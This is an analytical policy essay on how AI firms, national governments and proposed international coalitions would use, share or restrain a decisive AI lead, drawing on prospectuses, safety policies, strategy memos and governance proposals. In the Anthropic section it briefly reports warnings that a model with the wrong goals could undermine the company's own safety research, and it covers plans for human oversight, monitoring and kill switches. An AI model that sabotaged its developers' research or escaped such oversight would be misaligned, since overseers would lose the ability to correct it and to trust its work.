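Even so, Forethought prefers the coalition. Companies design their governance to run a business and have never tested it on political power. An AI that obeyed a chief executive could make that person a dictator, and if the board kept control, power would belong to the largest shareholders. Forethought also argues that most of the gain in representation comes from avoiding rule by one person. Expanding representation from one person to a hundred million multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, while expanding it from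 there to the whole world multiplies it by less than a hundred. These arguments apply to the world-government scenario, and Forethought doesn't claim that a coalition is best all things considered.

The two proposals conflict. Forethought expects a company to remain under control because its government can seize it. Bostrom wants to make seizure as difficult as possible, partly by placing data centres abroad. Making seizure harder would reassure investors but weaken the check that makes a company the safest owner in Forethought's scenario. The government could still regulate the company if regulators could keep up with it.

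### Why rivals doubt a leader's promises

A leader could calm its rivals by promising to share the gains and leave them alone. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines why other countries might not believe such a promise from the United States. It uses "trampling" to mean a state with a decisive strategic advantage threatening another country's survival. Fear of trampling might lead a rival to attack early.

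Patell and Guest warn that penalties that matter to a state today may seem trivial once it has overwhelming power. They also warn that the state's intentions may change, because new leaders take office or because power changes the existing ones.

In a simplified version of the model, an aggressive leader would gain 100 from trampling a rival and nothing from restraint. If it loses 30 in reputation by breaking a public pledge, it still gains 70, so the pledge would bind it only if the penalty were at least 100. Giving up 30 beforehand as a goodwill gesture is even weaker evidence of its intentions, because the 30 is gone whatever the leader does next, and an aggressive leader would gladly give it up to avoid an early attack.

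Patell and Guest suggest combining several measures that are weak on their own. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI should behave. It could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and stop the Pentagon from hiding AI-derived weapons programmes from all but a few members of Congress. Congress could insist on consultation before any first strike, including a covert one. A determined president might evade such rules, and voters might forgive a broken promise to an enemy. Announcing the rules could also alarm rivals, who might infer that new weapons were close.

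A more speculative option is to put computing power in escrow. The United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it mistreated others, the host could seize or destroy the chips, a material penalty that would not depend on voters' disapproval. But a dominant United States might recapture the chips or no longer need them, and rivals would have to be sure that it had no secret data centres at home.

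Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a realistic case, in which rivals don't know whether a decisive advantage is possible or whether the United States would abuse one. Modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent a war. The reassurance would not have to last forever if the rivals expected to catch up.

The same reasoning applies to promises to share. A leader that no longer needs customers or allies loses little by breaking its word. A company's shareholders can sue, which protects them as long as the state is stronger than the company and willing to enforce the law against it. As an added technical safeguard, Bostrom suggests data centres that shut down unless enough foreign governments keep sending them coded signals. A coalition could get similar protection by spreading its chips among its members so that none had enough to run the model alone.

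## What AI firms say they would do with a lead

AI companies make most of their promises about powerful AI in blog posts, charters and safety policies, which they can easily rewrite. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is more credible because US law lets investors sue if it misleads them. Companies must file this form before they sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026, and the sale raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

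Investors can sue Anthropic over a false statement or a concealed fact, but not for honestly describing a plan and later dropping it. Companies also have a legal incentive to list every danger they can think of. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the warnings, which make up about 30% of the filing, cover how AI could harm shareholders but not how it could harm everyone else.

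### Anthropic's plans for automated research

Anthropic intends to use AI to build better AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads this "closing the loop" as the core business plan, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes at length the prospectus's warnings about this plan. Anthropic's models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research, so a model with the wrong goals could undermine that work. Anthropic adds that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline". It also mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and describes the judgment-proof problem when it says that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

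Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for automated research. Anthropic reaches it if it has a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in a single year, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

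Anthropic's account changed twice in about two weeks. In October it warned investors that it might not notice a large acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened and added that it "may imminently meet" the threshold (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). On 10 November it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), which compared the three versions, found no separate announcement of this on Anthropic's website.

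Outsiders can check only part of the evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. According to Zinner, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) but redacted most of the evidence behind them, saying that it could speed up other developers.

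A factor of two does not necessarily produce a runaway lead. In Sytsma's formula, with the other values unchanged from the earlier example, m = 2 gives a λ of about 0.18, and the gap between leader and follower takes about four years to double. The comparison is loose because Anthropic measures gains in capability, while Sytsma's m refers to the pace of software progress.

### Whether Anthropic would hold back alone

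Anthropic plans to record all critical development activity once it reaches the threshold, and to use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and other AIs. It also plans more security research and more thorough tests of its models' goals. Development can continue under all of these measures. The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Zinner quotes Anthropic as saying that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

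Anthropic set a similar condition in June, when it said it would support a pause only if several well-funded labs near the frontier, in several countries, stopped on the same terms. Fortune (2026) called this unlikely while three of the main labs were preparing to sell shares. Anthropic will let in outside evaluators whether or not other labs do. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company says it will give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

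The 2 November amendment is firmer about automated research. According to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report that translates the passage, Anthropic does not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if this becomes technically possible. Anthropic is also considering changing its scaling policy to keep humans in control of development.

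When Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026, it dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. TIME reported that the new version committed the company to delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic would judge both conditions itself, and the promise would lapse if a rival caught up.

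Gan's model partly supports this reluctance to act alone, since a single lab that slows down achieves much less than a common rule does. But a company that never meant to slow down could make the same argument, and would risk little by offering a pause it expected its rivals to refuse. The February promise is a better test of Anthropic's intentions because it applies when the company has no close rival to use as an excuse.

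### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its public purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's benefit. The law does not specify how much weight each should get. In practice, the balance depends on who chooses the directors.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Buyers of ordinary shares split the other 49.9%. Employees receive shares that carry votes only on limited matters, and partners such as Amazon and Google mainly hold non-voting shares.

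Suppose the chief executive wants to release a model and the directors chosen by the Trust want to delay it for safety. Those directors are a majority, so they can outvote him. The Trust cannot order the delay itself. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus denies the Trust authority over strategy and daily management. Its only recourse is to replace directors who ignore its advice. Public shareholders who want the revenue can't force a release, because they can't remove the Trust's directors or outvote the founders.

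Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them, which would make it a strong check only when the company is divided. He also thinks the trustees look better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety. Four of the five seats are filled, by the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.

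*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the founders' power does not depend on how many ordinary shares they keep. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their special share follows the public vote. The share disappears once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days.

Lichtenberg's figures also give a rough measure of how much Anthropic would share. Its Public Benefit Fund owns about 5% of the company. Each founder owns about 240 million shares, roughly 1.4% of the company, and has pledged to give away 80% of them. Together, the fund and the founders' pledges come to about 13% of the company.

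Investors still have influence, because a board that is free to ignore their votes may need to sell them more shares. Rijo reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 and had signed about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases.

### OpenAI's charter, profit cap and foundation

OpenAI's best-known promise about a lead, made in its 2018 charter, was to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if that project came close to building AGI first. The charter gives as a typical trigger a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years.

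This promise is unusual because it would turn a close race into a merger, which greatly reduces the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values, takes safety seriously and is close enough to AGI, and no rival could take it to court for denying any of the three.

When OpenAI began to take investors' money in 2019, it set a legal cap on their profits. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above each investor's cap would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In May 2025, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would drop the cap because it had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong AI companies.

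In October 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

The foundation's stake pays it more than the cap would have if the company does ordinarily well, and less if one company gains an enormous lead. Suppose the cap had limited investors to $1 trillion in total. If the company paid out $1 trillion, the foundation would have received nothing under the cap, while its 26% stake gives it $260 billion. If the company paid out $10 trillion, the foundation would have received $9 trillion under the cap and gets $2.6 trillion from its stake, or somewhat more with the extra shares. OpenAI gave up the cap, which would have shared most of the gains from a decisive lead, on the grounds that such a lead no longer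 looked likely.

The restructuring also created some duties that outsiders can enforce. The attorneys general of Delaware and California let it proceed after OpenAI accepted conditions. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them, and its safety committee can stop a release even when OpenAI's risk rules would allow it. On paper, these terms are stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance several interests. At the time of the restructuring, however, nearly the same people sat on the boards of the company and the foundation, so the foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves.

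### Exceptions for when a rival moves ahead

Several companies have reserved the right to weaken their safeguards in response to what other developers do. The conditions differ between companies, which revise them often.

| Company and version | Trigger | What the company must then do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI rigorously confirms that a rival has developed or released a model with a high-risk capability and without comparable safeguards | Judge that relaxing would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival |
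| Anthropic, October 2024 (since replaced) | A rival passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other relevant developers do not adopt similar protections | Nothing specified |

OpenAI's last condition, that its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's, limits a downward spiral. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse and a rival's stop 60%. OpenAI could lower its own to 65%. A rival with the same rule could not then lower its own further, because it would have to stay above 65%. The trigger is the weak point, because OpenAI would find it hard to confirm what safeguards a rival applies to a model that the rival uses only internally.

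The OpenAI and Anthropic exceptions are for companies that have lost a lead or never had one. A company far ahead could not use them, because no rival would have the dangerous capability yet. Google DeepMind could use its exception even while leading, because the exception depends only on whether others adopt similar protections. The company reasons that some protections do society little good unless every developer has them.

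Meta's February 2025 framework has a similar effect without an explicit exception. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a rival has already released a model that makes the same attack possible, Meta's model no longer uniquely enables it, so Meta can give its model a lower risk rating.

### The windfall clause

O'Keefe and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose a way to make a company share the profits of a very large lead. A company would sign a binding promise to give away a rising share of any profits that are large relative to the output of the whole world. It would sign early, when nobody knows who will win and the expected cost is small. Their illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets:

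| Part of annual profit, as a share of world output | Share given away |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company that made a profit of $5 trillion in a year when world output was $268 trillion would give away about $488 billion, a little under 10% of its profit. It would give nothing from the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24 billion), which takes its profit to 1% of world output, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion).

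No company would owe much today. With world output at about $120 trillion, payments would start once a company's annual profit reached about $120 billion, while Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, annualized, is $68 billion. The clause also depends on reported profit, so a leader that kept its best AI for internal research and reinvested everything might owe nothing while its power grew. It could also move profits to a company that had not signed.

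No leading AI developer is known to have adopted the clause. A company that signed alone would be less attractive to investors than its rivals, even though it would be unlikely ever to have to pay. OpenAI came closest with its profit cap, which it has since abandoned.

### Which promises bind

Courts or state officials can enforce a few of these commitments. Investors can sue Anthropic if its prospectus misled them, and its corporate charter sets out the voting rights of the Trust and the founders. The OpenAI Foundation owns its shares outright, and the two attorneys general can act if OpenAI breaks the conditions it accepted. Anthropic's duty to balance public and private interests is harder to enforce, because Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue over it, which excludes people harmed by Claude who don't hold such a stake.

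An AI firm's safety framework binds it only until the firm changes it. Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, which is tiny beside the revenue from a frontier model. But the developer may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's February promise to delay when it is ahead and OpenAI's limits on relaxing its safeguards can both be changed this way.

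The remaining promises are only statements of intent. They include OpenAI's offer to assist a rival close to AGI, Anthropic's support for an international pause and its intention not to let Claude build its successors unsupervised. The founders' pledges to give away most of their shares are enforceable only if they have signed binding agreements with the recipients.

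## What national strategy documents say about AI superiority

Governments also publish their intentions for AI, which outsiders are even less able to enforce than company promises. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which governs AI in American defence and intelligence, ends with a standard clause under which it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States, so an ally or a citizen who relied on it could not sue. Officials must still follow such documents, some of which set deadlines and move money.

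### Dominance and exports in the AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a quotation from President Trump, who calls it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Most of the plan covers how to achieve this through lighter regulation, more data centres and power stations, and faster adoption of AI by companies and the armed forces.

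Under the plan, the United States would also export complete packages of chips, models, software and standards to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance". The Commerce Department would choose groups of companies to supply these packages, and bodies such as the Export-Import Bank would help arrange the deals. The White House reasons that countries unable to buy American AI would turn to America's rivals and come to depend on them.

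This offer to share access comes with conditions. Buyers would have to meet American security requirements. Allies that sold adversaries goods that Washington restricts could face tariffs and the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to some foreign goods made with American technology. Members of the alliance would get no votes and no fixed share of anything, which makes it quite unlike the coalition that Forethought sketches.

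The plan is more permissive about open-weight models. It encourages American developers to publish them, partly because they could become global standards, but leaves the decision to each developer. The United States would give up some control in return for influence, since a country that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the US government later decides.

The plan acknowledges that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes AI hard to rely on in war. It recommends research on understanding and controlling models. It also recommends that CAISI work with developers to test frontier models for hacking and weapons risks, partly because American models probably give a preview of what adversaries will soon have. The plan doesn't specify any test result that should delay a release.

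### The War Department's memo of January 2026

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued its AI strategy on 9 January. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for how well a model's goals match its makers' intentions, but the passage is about the pace of adoption, and Hegseth may have meant agreement among the department's offices.

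The memo starts seven "pace-setting projects":

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Combat units and technology developers try out new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | AI agents help to manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Better simulations keep the United States ahead of opponents that use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Technical intelligence about an enemy leads to new weapons in hours instead of years |
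| Project Grant | Deterrence relies less on fixed postures and more on "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Three million military and civilian staff get leading AI models, at all classification levels |
| Enterprise Agents | The department works out how to build and use AI agents for office work |

Each project has a single leader, who had six months to give users a first version and must show progress every month. Every service and command had 30 days to name at least three further projects. The department's digital and AI office ranks all the projects by speed and impact, measures how quickly units adopt AI and how much they use it, and bases later funding mainly on usage and effect on missions. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review.

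These incentives resemble a case that Hart and colleagues leave out when they argue for public ownership: a government that rewards its own managers for haste. Hegseth did not tell anyone to skip tests, and a system that kept failing would presumably score badly for its effect on missions. But an officer who holds back a doubtful system loses points immediately, while the harm from fielding it may never occur, or may occur after the officer has moved on.

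#### New models within 30 days

Hegseth also wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. The target shows that the American state is far from owning an AI lead, since it is a customer trying to keep up with what the public can already buy. NSPM-11 likewise orders agencies to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff.

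Raschka's estimate of the open-weight gap helps to explain the hurry. If anyone can download an equally capable model 93 days after a proprietary one comes out, a military that fields the new model in 30 days can use it for 63 days before adversaries can run an equivalent. If fielding takes 180 days, adversaries will already have had an equivalent for 87 days. A slow military could therefore easily waste its country's entire lead, although the estimate rests on a general index and an army's advantage also depends on its data, training and weapons.

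#### The Barrier Removal Board

A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. The obstacles Hegseth lists include testing and certification, permission to run software on military networks, contracting rules, and limits on sharing data. The department itself imposes many of these. Its directive on autonomous weapons, for instance, is policy rather than law, and the memo does not exempt it from the board's power.

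The board can't waive requirements that Congress enacts. According to INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, the House and Senate committee versions of the 2026 defence bill both included provisions requiring the secretary to develop rules for governing AI and to set up teams to oversee and assess models. Such provisions are the firmest restraint on a department that is moving quickly, if Congress writes them precisely enough for someone to notice a breach.

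#### "Any lawful use"

The memo gave officials 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. Under those terms, a supplier can't use its own policies to forbid a use the law allows. For example, a company couldn't prohibit the use of its AI in fully autonomous weapons if the law permitted them.

In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the law firm Holland & Knight expects tension between these terms and the safety guardrails common in commercial AI, and suggests that some companies may need separate products for military and civilian customers. Separate products would weaken one of the few outside checks on a security state. A company that sells to schools and banks has a reputation to protect when it also sells to an army, but a military version with its own rules would partly shield that reputation from its military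 sales.

### What replaced the 2024 memorandum

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, which President Biden signed in October 2024, also aimed to keep the United States ahead, but came with more restrictions. The framework Biden ordered in it banned some uses of AI, such as removing humans from critical steps in the president's decisions to use nuclear weapons. For "high-impact" uses, agencies had to weigh the risks beforehand, test the system, keep people in charge of it and list it in a yearly inventory, although they could grant waivers.

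Biden gave the testing of frontier models mainly to a civilian body, the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). It was to test at least two models before release, if their developers agreed. The tests covered whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and whether it could automate the development of other dangerous models. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the Energy Department were to run classified tests of hacking and nuclear risks.

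NSPM-11 rescinded the 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026, but several of the old memorandum's ideas reappear in the new one. Commanders and agency heads are still accountable for how their staff use AI, and they must still respect the constitution, civil liberties and privacy law. Agencies still fund research on reliability and help AI companies guard against foreign theft. CAISI's tests with developers also continue, under the Action Plan. The new memorandum bars national security agencies from developing or using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. It does not mention nuclear weapons, and it drops Biden's commitments to human rights, global norms and "equitable access to AI's benefits".

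Trump's memorandum also says that no company may have the ability to disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This addresses Hart and colleagues' concern that a private supplier could hold a country's defences to ransom. It also means that a company that found a serious flaw in a model already in military use could not switch the model off on its own authority.

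Commentators disagree about how much caution is left. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from governance to speed. EPIC, a privacy group, dismisses the passages on constitutional rights as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, is more favourable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, he argues that the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards, and moves testing into the agencies that will use the AI.

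Nguyen is right that the safeguards have substance. The memorandum requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines each of these words. It also gave agencies 120 days to submit standard testing methods. As a presidential order, it outranks Hegseth's memo, which officials must revise where the two conflict. But it has no rule for what an official should do when a model fails a test and commanders want it "without delay". The agencies that want the model also judge the test results, and nobody outside the chain of command has to approve them.

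### China's civilian and military texts

The Chinese State Council's 2017 development plan set the goal of making the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. China's more recent civilian documents are mostly about using AI. The State Council's August 2025 AI Plus initiative calls for intelligent devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation.

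China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 builds on recommendations that the Communist Party's Central Committee adopted in October 2025. The recommendations call for seizing the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications. The language is competitive, but the goal is an economy that uses AI everywhere, which China could achieve without having the best model. A state with this goal has less reason to hide its models than one that hopes to surprise an enemy.

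Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its own plan. The Chinese plan supports cross-border open-source communities, help for developing countries with infrastructure and training, and a shared system for testing AI's risks. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably headquartered in Shanghai.

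China's offer sounds more generous than the American one, but China made it while its best models were behind. A country that is behind benefits from open models and rules against monopoly, so its support for them doesn't show what it would do with a lead. The United States was less willing to support wide access to nuclear technology when it alone had the bomb than after others had caught up. China's promise to share would be more credible if Chinese developers kept publishing their weights after taking the lead.

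China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and Chinese officers and military academics have since written a great deal about "intelligentised" warfare. In their account, AI helps commanders decide faster than the enemy, directs swarms of unmanned weapons, and influences what opponents believe. *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), by Elsa Kania, describes Chinese strategists who expected combat to become too fast for human minds to follow. Combat that fast would put pressure on any army to take humans out of decisions.

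The Party's recommendations of October 2025 combine both kinds of text. They promote AI across the economy and also call for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat forces, and of forces to counter them. The two don't strictly contradict each other, since a state can give away civilian models and keep its military systems secret. But the diplomatic plan is a poor guide to what China would do with an AI that had decisive military uses.

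Many Chinese military writers are also cautious about AI. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of their journal articles and found them worried about poor data, weak networks and systems that commanders could not trust. Such articles are expert debate rather than orders, so they are better evidence of what the army is thinking about than of what it will do.

### Britain and the European Union

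Neither Britain nor the EU plans for AI supremacy. Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan (January 2025) urges the country to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". The government accepted all 50 of its recommendations, including a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity for AI research by 2030. A new unit would work with private companies to give Britain a stake in frontier AI, which would bring a share of the profits and perhaps some influence over a company that another country could otherwise cut Britain off from.

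The European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan (April 2025) proposes up to five "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips. They are part of a programme meant to raise €200 billion, including €20 billion for the gigafactories. This is the official plan closest to a coalition's, because the EU already shares smaller computing centres among researchers and start-ups in its member states. However, it shares only computing power, not ownership of a frontier model.

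The EU also has a binding law, the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the rules that bind European firms would not apply to a European government acting as a security state.

Under the American plan, allies would rely on American AI exports, but Britain and the EU want to limit that reliance. If the American lead grew, those exports would become more valuable and harder to refuse, and European computing centres might be useful mainly in negotiations with Washington.

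### The documents and the four questions

The table covers the American documents and China's plan for global governance. It omits the British and European plans because Britain and Europe are trying to secure access and have no lead to use.

| Document | Deploy recklessly? | Share the gains? | Keep the lead secret? | Hold back for safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum, 2024 (rescinded) | Forbids some uses and sets safeguards for others, with waivers | Joint development with chosen allies; "equitable access" as a goal | Has a classified annex; guards models against theft | Voluntary tests before release; silent on pausing development |
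| US Action Plan, 2025 | Urges a "try-first" culture, with secure and reliable military use | Sells access to members of an American alliance | Encourages open weights; guards other models against theft | Tests for security risks; silent on delaying a model |
| War Department memo, 2026 | Fields new models within 30 days; a board can waive the department's own rules | Shares within the department; silent on outsiders | Has a classified annex | Silent |
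| NSPM-11, 2026 | Fields models "without delay", but requires testing and forbids a few uses | Shares data and models among agencies and findings about threats with allies; silent on economic gains | Calls for a classified annex; guards models against copying | Requires the means to correct a system; silent on pausing development |
| China's global plan, 2025 | Promotes wide use, with graded controls according to risk | Open-source models, infrastructure and training for developing countries | Favours open-source communities and sharing information about threats | Proposes common risk tests |

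The American documents are clearest about deployment. All three from the Trump administration call for faster deployment, and none describes a discovery about AI that should make the government stop.

### What a state would do after winning

No American document in the table explains what the United States would do once it had won the AI race. The web version of *America's AI Action Plan* promises Americans a new era of "human flourishing", prosperity and security, but does not describe how their government would treat anyone else. Hegseth expects military AI to be a race "for the foreseeable future". NSPM-11 promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries", and defines 11 terms but not "decisive". The word probably refers to military superiority, which is much less than the world domination in Bostrom's definition.

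The race's lack of an endpoint matters for safety because Aschenbrenner's case for racing depends on the leader using part of its lead to take precautions. These documents contain many instructions to extend the American lead but none to use it, and they set no margin, such as two years, at which the United States would slow down.

The documents offer rivals little reassurance. They contain no pledge to leave other states alone, and Patell and Guest consider such a promise hard to believe even when a government makes one. Biden came closest to describing a purpose beyond superiority when he wrote, in a sentence that is no longer policy, that America's success would depend on building global norms as well as on the "preeminence" of its technology.

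The omission has ordinary explanations. A government that published plans for a world it dominated would alarm its allies as well as its enemies, and officials who must secure their next budget seldom write about the decade after it. They may also doubt that anyone can win outright. The absence of a public plan is therefore weak evidence of a secret plan to dominate others, and somewhat better evidence that no agency is responsible for deciding when to stop.

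### How well the documents predict conduct

An instruction with a deadline and a named official is better evidence of what a government will do than a slogan. The Department of the Air Force has already issued its own *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* under Hegseth's memo. In it, Secretary Troy Meink tells every leader to dismantle barriers and calls carrying out the strategy "not optional". The call for speed has passed from the president's plan to Hegseth's department and then to one of the services, so it is the most reliable indication in these texts of what the government will do.

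Governments relax rules more readily when those rules limit capability. NSPM-11 orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their AI, a provision that followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Yet Breaking Defense reported that the NSA was using Anthropic's Claude Mythos and that the memorandum's waivers, which last up to a year, allowed this. Similarly, the Action Plan calls for strong controls on exports of sensitive technology, but Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chips.

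Each document also addresses a particular audience. The Action Plan talks about winning partly to appeal to American industry and voters. Li was speaking to countries that fear being left out. Hegseth was trying to get a huge bureaucracy to move, and may have exaggerated his tolerance for risk to do so. The vocabulary can also mislead. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an order in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so later federal documents may use "super intelligence" to refer to ordinary chatbots.

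Directives can also be short-lived. The 2024 memorandum lasted about 19 months, only slightly longer than the technology gap takes to double at the top of Sytsma's range. If an American lead grew at that pace, the government might well start building it under one set of rules and use it under another.

The hardest problem is that the public can't read the classified annexes, where a state would most naturally write down what it intends to do with a decisive lead. Biden's memorandum and Hegseth's memo each have one, and NSPM-11 called for another by 3 September 2026. Hegseth ordered faster work on the secret projects in his annex as well as on the public ones. Readers outside the government can't tell whether an annex contains riskier programmes than the open text or stricter limits that officials don't want an enemy to know about.

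## What proposed AI coalitions would share and withhold

A state can keep its plans for an AI lead classified, but a coalition has to write down much of its bargain in advance, because governments won't pay for a joint project without knowing what they will get. No group of governments has agreed such terms for a frontier model, so the detailed proposals come from researchers, who wrote them without having to negotiate.

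### Nine founders and an American majority

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes unusually specific terms, though he warns that the details are almost certainly wrong. The project would have nine founding members. Five (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to making advanced chips. Other countries, including China, could join later. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its chip factories, to make Chinese membership more likely.

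The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as would otherwise happen. Member countries would ban frontier training outside the project, meaning any run that used more than 10²⁷ computing operations, unless the project gave permission and inspectors checked that the model wasn't learning to automate AI research. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for automated research, so such a ban would probably now have to stop work already under way.

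The United States would own 52% of the project and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries, companies and individuals. Votes would be proportional to equity, so the United States could decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

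The founders' agreement matters because only countries can vote. If companies bought the whole 23%, and the project counted votes only among the other 77%, the United States would hold 52/77 of the vote, or 67.5%. That is just over two thirds, so the other founders' consent would be the only check on the United States. MacAskill's draft treaty, at the end of the same note, omits the requirement for the founders' agreement.

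The founders would also share physical control. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would encrypt the model's weights so that unlocking them would require six founders acting together.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a footnoted version of the proposal, suggests doing this with Shamir's secret sharing. In the simplest case, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person receives a different point on the line. Any two people can draw the line and read off the key. A single person's point reveals nothing about the key, because lines through that point can cross the axis at any height. To require six founders, the method uses a curve that takes six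 points to determine.

Encryption protects stored weights, but computers normally have to decrypt a model to run it, so a government with half the data centres within its borders might seize a working copy. MacAskill includes the kill switches to deter this. He concedes that the United States might refuse them, and mentions a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. A founder with 2% of the chips could then protest, but could hardly stop the project.

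### What members and outsiders would get

Members would receive a say in decisions, the right to buy advanced chips and a share of profits in proportion to their investment. Companies that invested would also receive profits but could not vote.

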